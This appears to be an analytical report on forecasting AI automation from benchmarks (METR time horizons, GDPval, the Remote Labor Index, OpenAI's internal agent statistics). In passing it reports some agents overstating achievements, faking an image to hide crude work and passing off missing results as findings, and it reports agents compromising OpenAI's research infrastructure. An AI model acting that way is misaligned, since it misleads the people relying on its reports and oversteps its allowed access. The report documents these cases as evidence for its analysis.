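Scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly under maintainer review than under automatic testing. But the difference was only 4.1 points among models that were the best when they came out, with a standard error of 12.1, and on scikit-learn scores rose faster under maintainer review.

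Percentage points are also the wrong unit for this question. Suppose that maintainer review always makes the horizon seven times shorter, and that the slope is 1. On tasks of a given length, a weak model might pass the tests 12.5% of the time and satisfy maintainers 2% of the time, a gap of about 10 points. A better model would pass 73% of the time and satisfy them 27% of the time, a gap of about 45 points. For a very good model, the figures would be 98% and 87.5%, a gap of about 10 points again. The gap widens and then narrows, even though maintainer review shortens every model's horizon by the same factor.

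Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports a check of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. METR had assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. When it checked 27 problems, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change, but it hadn't picked those problems at random. The true gap is therefore probably a bit smaller than 24 points, but it is unlikely to disappear, because maintainers also turned down many solutions that passed the tests.

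METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a change after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so today's agents may do considerably better. But who notices the faults matters for a forecast of automation, because an agent that needs a maintainer to find them saves time but doesn't yet work alone.

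### Costlier tasks and judgement

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found the same pattern in much stronger models. Agents did somewhat worse on costlier tasks than on cheaper ones of the same length, but their horizons doubled at a similar rate on both. One plausible reason for the lower success rate is that AI companies train models on huge numbers of tasks, so those tasks have to be cheap. Costlier tasks would then be less like the ones the models were trained on.

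The similar doubling times are good evidence against the simplest sceptical view, that agents improve only on tasks that are cheap to produce in large numbers. They also extend the 2025 result to longer tasks and newer models. But they don't settle whether agents are improving as fast at work where success is a matter of opinion.

METR tested that kind of work separately. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs, and they were unusually well placed to judge because designing evaluations is a large part of their own work. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a similar exercise, based on a set of rated conceptual arguments, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (METR 2026). Feedback on both kinds of task is slow or unclear. Researchers can't tell whether an evaluation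 is good until they have used it for a while, and there is no test for whether a philosophical argument is good.

METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But according to Newsroom America, METR also rated the performance of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar was probably lower than being useful to METR, since the two findings are otherwise hard to reconcile. They suggest that models have improved a lot at designing evaluations but still aren't good enough to replace the people who design them.

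Moving from below a bar to just above it is progress, but two ratings a year apart can't give a doubling time. They don't show how much better the later model was, or how much further models have to improve to match a good researcher. Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Open-ended research

Judgement matters most on the research route to transformative AI, but it is hard to test. Testers are unsure how to score an answer unless the correct one is already known, and in that case the question may be in the model's training data. Some researchers have sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but reviewers are overworked and often disagree.

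Kirgis and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents the central question of a good unpublished paper, then asked its authors to grade the result. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to work on two questions, both from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

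Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had also answered the question themselves, and may have been hard on a different approach. But neither problem explains why the agents succeeded at the engineering and failed at the research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that earlier tests missed this gap because they covered only narrow tasks with easily verified results. It also argues that success on those tasks had led people to speculate that AI was about to start improving itself.

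Epoch AI reached a similar result with a different kind of test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that human researchers had developed and the models hadn't seen. Epoch AI reported that after thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

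In this test, the models could measure whether a method worked, so a lack of clear feedback can't fully explain their failure. They also had to come up with a good idea, and they could test only a limited number of ideas because experiments cost money. Training on tasks with automatic scoring helps a model most when it can make thousands of cheap attempts, which is rarely possible in this kind of research.

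The models also overstated their achievements in their reports. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on AI to do research, because a manager can cope with a failure much more easily when it is reported honestly than when it is reported as a success.

However, Epoch AI set a very high standard by choosing a human method that had worked. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have invented anything as good. The models couldn't match one of the field's recent successes, but they may have been no worse than an ordinary researcher.

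In a June evaluation by METR (2026), Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. But on an open-ended research task, it showed poor judgement about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate cutting-edge research projects lasting several weeks.

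The best counterevidence comes from TasteVal, a test by P-Zero Research of how well models choose experiments. A fixed coding agent carries out whatever the model proposes, so the model gets no credit for programming skill. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Matches Best Human Baseline Using About 43% of Resources* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 equalled the best human result on eight AI research tasks with less than half the experimental resources. So models have some research judgement. They seem to be good at choosing the next experiment when the goal is fixed and each result guides the next choice. Choosing the goal is a different skill, which Mythos 5 lacked in METR's test.

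### A fixed delay or a growing gap?

This evidence has two possible interpretations. One is that messy work lags behind tidy work by a constant number of doublings, and whatever makes models better at tidy tasks also makes them better at messy ones. In that case, a forecaster only has to add a delay. The other is that training on tasks that a program can check mostly improves performance on such tasks, so the gap grows.

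The difference is enormous for a forecast. Suppose the best agent has a horizon of 40 hours on tidy tasks in November 2026 and a horizon seven times shorter on messy ones, about the gap that METR found for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On tidy tasks, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and reaches 200 hours in July 2027. For messy tasks, the date depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time on messy tasks | Messy horizon reaches 200 hours | Tidy horizon divided by messy horizon in November 2028 |
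|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | June 2028 | 7 |
| 7 months | November 2029 | 66 |
| 12 months | January 2032 | 178 |

The first reading fits the trends METR measured on messier tasks in 2025 and costlier ones in 2026. It also fits agents' improvement at designing evaluations, a skill that companies can't easily train with an automatic test.

The second reading has a plausible mechanism. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and a program can provide millions of scores where a human expert can provide a few hundred. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all mainly of programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth, a machine learning test called WeirdML. Models took that test without outside tools, a set-up that recent training hadn't focused on. However, the test had only about a year of earlier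 data, so a real acceleration could easily have gone unnoticed. Naam also reads OpenAI's internal success rates as a sign that the gap is growing, though these cover only four months.

For moderately messy software tasks, a constant gap is better supported than a growing one, because METR has looked twice for a slower trend without finding it. For judgement, neither has much support, because each test of open-ended research measures the gap at only one point in time, and a large gap today is equally likely whether it is constant or growing. A forecaster who extends METR's trend to research judgement is therefore relying on an analogy with software.

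Even if training on checkable tasks can't close the gap, other methods might. Companies can pay experts to grade work, or train one model to grade another's work against written criteria. The second reading is a prediction about one training method, so it would support a long delay only if the alternatives also failed or were very slow.

To tell the readings apart, researchers would need to give the same messy tasks to several generations of models, have people grade the results without knowing which model did the work, and time skilled humans on the same tasks. They should compare horizons rather than pass rates, because the gap in pass rates can change even when the lag is constant. If messy horizons double every seven months and tidy ones every 3.6 months, the ratio would triple in a year. METR's uncertainty about a single model's horizon is often more than threefold, so it would take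 several models, or about two years, to be confident that the ratio had changed.

The graders would also have to keep their standards fixed. METR notes that open-source maintainers may change what they accept as agents write and review more of the code. Each research question can be used only until its answer is published, so later models need new ones. Because these may be easier or harder, a human team would have to attempt each one under the same conditions.

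AI companies could get an answer sooner, because they have versions of the same model from before and after training on checkable tasks. They could have experts grade both versions on work that no program can score. If the expert grades kept rising with the automatic scores as training continued, that would favour a constant lag. If the expert grades levelled off while the automatic scores kept rising, the gap would be growing, and METR's trend would be a poor guide to when AI could take over research.

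## What do tests built from paid work show about the timing of automation?

To find out whether agents can do real jobs, researchers have built several tests from work that people are paid to do. The results vary widely. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of the tasks in GDPval, but on only 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI). Someone who saw only one of these numbers might expect remote jobs to disappear very soon or not for years, depending on which one they saw.

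### How the tests are built

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. OpenAI chose occupations that consist mainly of computer work and pay a lot in total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. The average task takes about seven hours.

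People who work in the occupation each task is drawn from grade a public subset of 220 GDPval tasks. They compare the AI's work with a professional's, both unlabeled, and choose the better one or call it a tie. A grader's first comparison takes almost two hours on average. When GDPval launched in autumn 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, published in April 2026. OpenAI left GDPval out of the results it published with GPT-6 Astra that September.

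GDPval counts ties in the AI's favour, so an AI exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If graders called 20% of the comparisons ties, for example, it would win half of the rest and score 60%. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore still somewhat worse than the professionals, and GPT-5.5 is clearly better than them at these tasks.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on 240 whole projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for clients on the online marketplace Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Each project includes the brief, the input files, the freelancer's finished work, the price and the hours it took. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000. Three people compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if most of them think its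 work meets the brief equally well and that a reasonable client would accept it.

The best agent at launch, Manus, successfully completed 2.5% of the projects. It would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so the projects it completed were cheaper than average. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

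*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) contains 480 tasks created by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The agent works in a simulated office with shared files and applications, and an AI model marks its answer against a list of criteria. The agent has to meet every criterion to pass, according to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which ran agents on the suite. The best score at launch was 24%.

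*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software company in which agents browse internal websites, write code and message co-workers. It is the only one of the four suites in which agents have to deal with co-workers. The best agent completed 30% of the tasks.

| Suite | Average human time | What counts as success | Best score at launch | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
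| GDPval | 7 hours | Graders rate it at least as good as a professional's work | 47.6% | 84.9% (April 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | It meets every criterion on a list | 24% | 30% (February 2026) |
| RLI | 29 hours | It is as good as the freelancer's work and a client would accept it | 2.5% | 15.8% (July 2026) |

### Why the scores are so far apart

The biggest reason is probably that the two tests cover different kinds of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and the results are usually text or Microsoft Office files. The RLI consists mostly of things like 3D models, videos, floor plans and music. The RLI's mix is partly a side effect of its grading. Judges view the work in a web browser, so Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that they couldn't easily evaluate that way, such as back-end programming, which removed some of the work that AI does best.

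Agents are bad at checking whether something looks or sounds right. In the original RLI results, judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Agents did much better on RLI projects that involved writing reports or simple audio editing.

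RLI projects also tend to have more parts, and one bad part can make the whole project fail. One project asks for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of getting each of the six parts right, it would complete the project only 26% of the time. APEX-Agents requires an agent to meet every criterion to pass a task, which lowers scores in the same way. An agent that meets 74% of the criteria would pass only 30% of tasks with four independent criteria.

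Project length is not a fully convincing explanation for agents' worse results on the RLI. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, suggest that agents do worse partly because RLI projects take people longer, and models do win less often on GDPval's longer tasks. But within the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that agents did at least as well on projects that took people longer. The type of project seems to matter so much that it hides any effect of length. For example, an agent may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet finish digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

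METR's trend is hard to apply to remote work in general, because time horizons mean little where longer tasks aren't harder for AI. Even if METR's doubling time is exactly right, we can't use it to predict when agents will be able to do 30-hour freelance projects.

The amount of context helps explain the low scores on APEX-Agents. GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and only the necessary files. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out what information it needed. In APEX-Agents, the agent has to find the right documents among duplicates and files from unrelated projects. But context can't explain why the RLI is harder than GDPval, because RLI projects also come with everything the agent needs.

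The RLI's definition of success is no stricter than GDPval's. In GDPval, work that is usable but slightly worse than the professional's counts as a loss. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate GPT-5's losses, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". Only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". On the RLI, slightly worse work can still pass if a client would accept it. The RLI's judges know which work is the freelancer's, which may make them harsher on the AI, but even a lenient judge would reject some of the AI's work, such as an eight-second video.

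A test's starting score also depends on how hard its makers wanted it to be. The makers of APEX-Agents used AI models to help make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work. So a 30% score doesn't mean that AI can do 30% of a lawyer's work. The kinds of work agents fail at, and how quickly those are changing, are more useful for a forecast.

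### How quickly the scores are rising

The RLI is the most useful of these suites for measuring future progress, because agents still fail most of its projects. A simple extrapolation assumes that the best agent's odds of success keep growing by the same factor each month. Those odds rose from 1 to 39 at launch to about 1 to 5 in July 2026, roughly a sevenfold increase in eight months. At that rate, the best agent would pass on half of the projects in about February 2027 and on 90% in autumn 2027.

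These dates depend heavily on one model, Fable 5. Without it, the best score in July would have been 8.3%, and the same calculation would give October 2027 for half of the projects and December 2028 for 90%. Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 successes out of 240, so its success rate on similar projects could easily be anywhere from 11% to 21%.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports an earlier, slightly higher figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes in all 240 projects, so the Center for AI Safety probably ran the other 22 afterwards.

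Some of the improvement came from better testing. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had only an hour per project, and much of the software they needed wasn't installed. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other models had $50. But better testing can't explain all of the improvement, because Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and software than the first agents and still scored only 4%.

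Agents may also be more expensive than they look. If Fable 5 spent its whole budget on every project, each success would cost about $950, including the cost of more than five failures. The average freelancer charged about $600. The client would also have to check the failed work. If the pass rate rose to 90%, the cost per success would fall to $167 without any change in the budget per project.

Scores also depend on who does the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people on the average score of older models, but it scored newer models far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9% instead of 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 18.8% instead of 8.3%. An AI judge has to open and inspect the files, which agents are bad at. A sudden jump on a test like this may therefore not be real if an AI did the grading.

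GDPval can't show much more progress, because the best models already win or tie so often. Newer tests of professional work leave more room for improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 41.4% on one of these, AutomationBench, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores like these are rising quickly, but a test can go from new to nearly solved without any job being automated, as GDPval did.

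### From tasks to jobs

Even a perfect score on all these tests wouldn't mean that agents can do whole jobs. GDPval leaves out tasks that require talking to other people, confidential personal data, a company's own software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. The RLI leaves out projects that involve a team or a conversation with the client. Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

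Epoch AI got closer to real jobs by testing agents on its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with an answer-length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

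These scores slightly understate what agents can do. Epoch AI dropped one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that task in its daily work. If researchers remove tasks as agents master them, the average score can stay low while agents take over more of the job.

Suppose a worker spends 40 hours a week producing one report, and AI learns to do 80% of the work instantly and perfectly. The other 20%, such as interviewing clients, still takes eight hours per report, so the worker can now produce five reports a week. A faster or cheaper AI wouldn't raise that number, because all 40 hours already go to work that AI can't do. Output could rise further only if the employer found a way to make each report with fewer interviews.

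In practice the worker also has to check what the AI produces. If a is the share of the job's time that AI takes over, and c is the time needed to check that work as a fraction of the time it used to take, then:

output per worker = 1 / (1 − a + a × c)

For GDPval's tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional needs 109 minutes to check work that would take 404 minutes to do, so c is about 0.27. The table shows how much difference this makes if the AI never makes a mistake:

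| Share of the job AI takes over | Output per worker without checking | Output per worker with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.4 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 3.3 times |
| 100% | No limit | 3.7 times |

Having agents do all of a job instead of 80% of it raises output by only about half if people still check the work, but it removes the limit that human time puts on output if they don't. So employers will get the largest gains only when they trust agents enough to stop checking most of their work.

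Mistakes reduce the gains further. GPT-5 did GDPval's tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals. But if a professional checks the result and redoes the task whenever the AI's work isn't better than a person's, the process is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. Letting the AI keep trying until it succeeds raises this to 1.39. Patwardhan and colleagues think these figures are a bit too low, because people would get better at instructing the AI and checking its work. If a model succeeded 85% of the time and everything else stayed the same, the process with a single AI attempt would be 2.3 times faster than working without AI.

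A fivefold rise in output per worker could still put four in five workers out of a job if customers want only as many reports as before. Nobody has to lose their job if cheaper reports lead customers to want five times as many.

The economy as a whole has the same kind of bottleneck. Suppose remote jobs make up 30% of all work (an invented figure), output per worker in those jobs rises fivefold, and the workers no longer needed there move to other jobs. If the economy still needs the output of remote and other jobs in the same proportions, total output rises by only about 32%, because the other 70% of the work takes as long as before. That would be extraordinary growth if it happened in a few years, but far smaller than the change the industrial revolution brought.

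Mazeika and colleagues give a reason to expect more than this. When calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, those people could learn jobs that calculators couldn't do. An AI with most of a person's general abilities might learn the new jobs too. The bottleneck argument assumes that AI will remain unable to do the other 20% of the job. It is a good argument about how a particular model can affect the economy, but it doesn't establish that the next model will face the same limit.

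### How long would employers take to switch?

The economy could also take years to change after agents became good enough. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Benchmarks mostly measure the first. The others are slower, because companies have to learn by experience where a technology works, change how they organise work and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades.

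Electricity is one of their main examples. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories and the way people worked in them. Patwardhan and colleagues accept this history and say it is why they measure what AI can do instead of waiting for economic statistics to change. On this view, a high GDPval score is an early warning that could come many years before the economy changes.

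Remote work is unusually easy to hand over to AI agents. Workers already receive instructions and files through a computer and send the results back the same way, so an employer doesn't need to rebuild a factory. Someone who hires a freelancer for each project could use an agent for the next one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Epoch AI's chart task is a small example of how quickly an employer can switch when an agent is good enough.

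None of this shows that companies will hand over whole jobs quickly. Using a chatbot is much easier than giving an agent access to customer accounts and taking the blame for its mistakes. Epoch AI is a small organisation that specialises in AI, so it should be among the first to switch. Freelance markets should react early too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work. But projects related to AI had larger budgets and more hours, so for now, at least some of the change is creating work for freelancers.

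The two sides may be right about different stages. When an agent does 80% of a job, the employer has to reorganise the other 20%, decide who checks what and retrain people, which is the slow process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. An agent that can do the whole job, including asking colleagues questions and learning the company's habits, could fit into the existing organisation like a new employee. The delay could get much shorter as agents approach 100%. Laws, contracts and the need to build trust would still slow adoption, most of all in fields like medicine where mistakes are dangerous.

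This delay affects the date more than the extrapolation does. If agents reach 90% on the RLI between autumn 2027 and the end of 2028, and employers take two years to respond, large changes in that kind of work would come in about 2030. If employers take 20 years, the changes would come in the late 2040s. Benchmark scores can't show how long employers will take. On the research route to transformative AI, the delay should be shorter, because the companies that build the agents are also the first to use them.

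### What score would be strong evidence?

A higher score on GDPval wouldn't be strong evidence that agents can do remote jobs, because the best models already beat professionals on its tasks and employers still need those professionals. A score of 90% on the RLI would be much stronger evidence, because it would mean agents could finish whole projects in many of the areas where they are now weakest.

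As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that, by the end of 2028, agents will be able to do most remote jobs with no more supervision than an employee gets. Suppose also that a GDPval score of 95% before then is 95% likely if agents will reach that level and 70% likely if they won't. Seeing that score should raise the forecast only from 20% to 25%. If the corresponding probabilities for a score of 90% on the RLI are 70% and 10%, seeing that score instead should raise the forecast from 20% to 64%.

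The RLI result would deserve that much weight only if people graded the work, the projects were new, and the agent cost less than a freelancer, including the cost of its failures. Researchers should also have a second group of freelancers do the same projects. If judges found only 80% of the second group's work as good as the original, an agent that scored 80% would match a typical freelancer, and 90% would be too strict a standard.

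Even then, the evidence would cover only projects with a clear brief and no colleagues. For ordinary remote jobs, the best test would be to choose jobs at random from many employers, give an agent all of the employee's work for several months, and see whether it meets the standard for keeping the job. If it did so in nine out of ten jobs, it would be hard to argue that remote work can't be automated. The closest test to this, Epoch AI's, covers only a handful of tasks at one employer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard for employees.

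## How often do agents succeed at the work people actually give them?

AI companies have a much larger record of agents at work than any outside tester, because their own researchers use agents all day. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In October 2026, its agents finished, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By November, the best models had a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours on METR's suite, meaning they were estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long. The gap suggests that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work, but part of it exists because OpenAI and METR measure success differently.

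### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI published two reports titled *Research acceleration* in 2026, one on 6 September and one on 18 November. Both cover coding agents in its research organisation, where the tasks are whatever staff needed done that day. Nobody wrote an answer key for these tasks or timed a person doing them.

OpenAI therefore uses an agentic classifier, an AI agent that reads the records of past sessions and sorts each task into a band by how long a person would probably need to do it. The September figures include only tasks with a clear outcome and exclude any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

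Leaving out the unclear cases could change the reported success rate a lot. Suppose 40 out of 100 sessions clearly succeeded, 30 clearly failed and 30 were unclear. The reported success rate would be 57% (40 of 70), but the true rate could be from 40% to 70%. If researchers tend to abandon failing sessions without comment, the unclear cases include a larger share of failures than the clear ones, and the reported rate is too high.

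An AI judge can also overrate newer models, as the Center for AI Safety's did on freelance projects. Success is probably easier for OpenAI's classifier to judge, because code often either runs or doesn't, and a dissatisfied researcher usually asks for changes. But if the classifier also overrates newer models, some of the apparent improvement since March isn't real.

### What the agents finished

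The November report gave success rates without human intervention for two bands, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The odds of success rose about 2.9-fold in the shorter band and 3.6-fold in the longer one. If the odds kept growing at that pace, agents would succeed 90% of the time in both bands by early 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but the similar dates are weak evidence that it will, because the extrapolation uses only two months of data and assumes that researchers keep giving agents the same kinds of tasks.

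Agents succeed much more often when people help them. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so the overall success rate was more than twice the rate without help. The reports don't measure how much help the agents needed, because typing "use the other dataset" and explaining the whole approach again each count as one intervention.

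This also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern" even though its agents, working alone, failed most half-day tasks. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system that needs frequent correction still meets that definition.

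Success also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the inference tasks as complex.

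Success rates differ by 54 percentage points between these two kinds of work, but differed by only 11 between the two length bands in October. A task's length may therefore be a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. Watching a training run for four hours involves a lot of waiting, so it can be far easier than writing inference code for an hour. The inference tasks may also have been longer on average, which would explain part of the difference.

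The data include very little work on choosing what to research. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output in every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny share. A rising success rate is therefore evidence that agents are getting better at carrying out research, but almost no evidence about their research taste.

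### What the usage figures mean

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use of agents in the company's research department, measured by the amount of text the models produced, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Use rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department.

At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. For a researcher at the 90th percentile, daily use rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000.

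These amounts don't measure how much more work the agents did. OpenAI notes that researchers may have switched to more expensive models and that changes in the models' behavior also affect the cost. Most of the rise up to August came after late July, which Willison (2026) guesses is when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase came from a higher price per task.

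The most quoted figure from September was the 3.1 agent-workdays that OpenAI's research organisation used for every human workday. OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, but Fortune (2026) reported the figure as three days of research output for every day that people worked. Because a workday is eight hours, one agent that runs day and night counts as three workdays a day even if it gets nothing useful done. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the same objection and adds that OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so it is hard to tell how many of the extra experiments came from agents.

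Researchers' behaviour is better evidence that the agents are useful, because it doesn't depend on an AI classifier. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions.

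In the November report, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The definition of an Automated Coder involves a similar trade, but the company would have to be willing to give up all of its software engineers. The median answer shows that researchers value the agents, but it is well short of that milestone. The trade was also hypothetical, so researchers may have overstated how many colleagues they would give up.

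### Researchers choose which tasks to hand over

METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers choose what to give their agents and change their minds as the agents improve. OpenAI warned that this could have affected its comparison between March and October. The effect can go in either direction, as this invented example shows for tasks of the same length:

| Month | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of easy tasks | Overall success |
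|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60% | 10% | 50% | 35% |
| October, if researchers hand over harder work | 80% | 30% | 10% | 35% |
| October, if researchers hand over easier work | 60% | 10% | 90% | 55% |

In the second row, agents have improved a great deal, but the overall rate hasn't changed because researchers now trust them with harder work. In the third, the agents are no better, but the overall rate has risen by 20 points.

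People probably give agents harder tasks after seeing them succeed at easier ones. OpenAI's September report says that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length only partly controls for this increase in difficulty, because a three-hour task can be routine or very difficult.

Running several agents on the same problem can also lower the recorded success rate. If a researcher starts four agents and one solves the problem, the researcher has what they wanted, but the record could contain one success and three failures. OpenAI says that more of its researchers now run at least four agents at the same time, but it doesn't say how often those agents work on the same problem.

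Other changes would raise the success rate even if the models didn't improve. Researchers learn which tasks agents can't do and stop assigning them, and they learn to write clearer instructions. OpenAI's agents were also monitoring many more training runs in August than in January, and monitoring runs is the work they do best.

A change in the mix of tasks probably can't explain the whole rise. If the two-to-four-hour band had contained only inference code (25% success) and training runs (79% success), training runs would have had to grow from zero to 39% of the tasks to lift the overall rate from 25% to 46%, a very large change in seven months. But a smaller change could easily account for several of the 23 points.

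OpenAI's research also changed between the March and October tasks, with somewhat different priorities and stricter rules. In July, the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. According to EconoTimes, work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September.

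### Is the gap really 33-fold?

Naam used the company data to argue that benchmark trends are a bad guide to real work. Naam first estimated agents' time horizons inside OpenAI and Google, meaning the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time. METR hadn't tested the same models, so Naam estimated their time horizons on METR's suite from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The estimated benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

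Naam also compared the internal horizons with the best horizon any model would have had on 1 September, which is 26.7 hours by the same conversion. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Google's own conclusions fit a short horizon. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the research were becoming automated, with humans still involved.

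METR's formula gives a rough check on OpenAI's horizon. It sets the odds of success at (h / t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon, t is the task's length and β is the slope. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two bands are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In October, the odds of success were 0.85 for the shorter band and 0.54 for the longer one. The curve through both points has a slope of 0.66, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so this step seems sound.

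The 80% horizon is very sensitive to small errors, though, because 16 minutes is far below either band. If agents had succeeded on 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and the 50% horizon would rise by only about five minutes.

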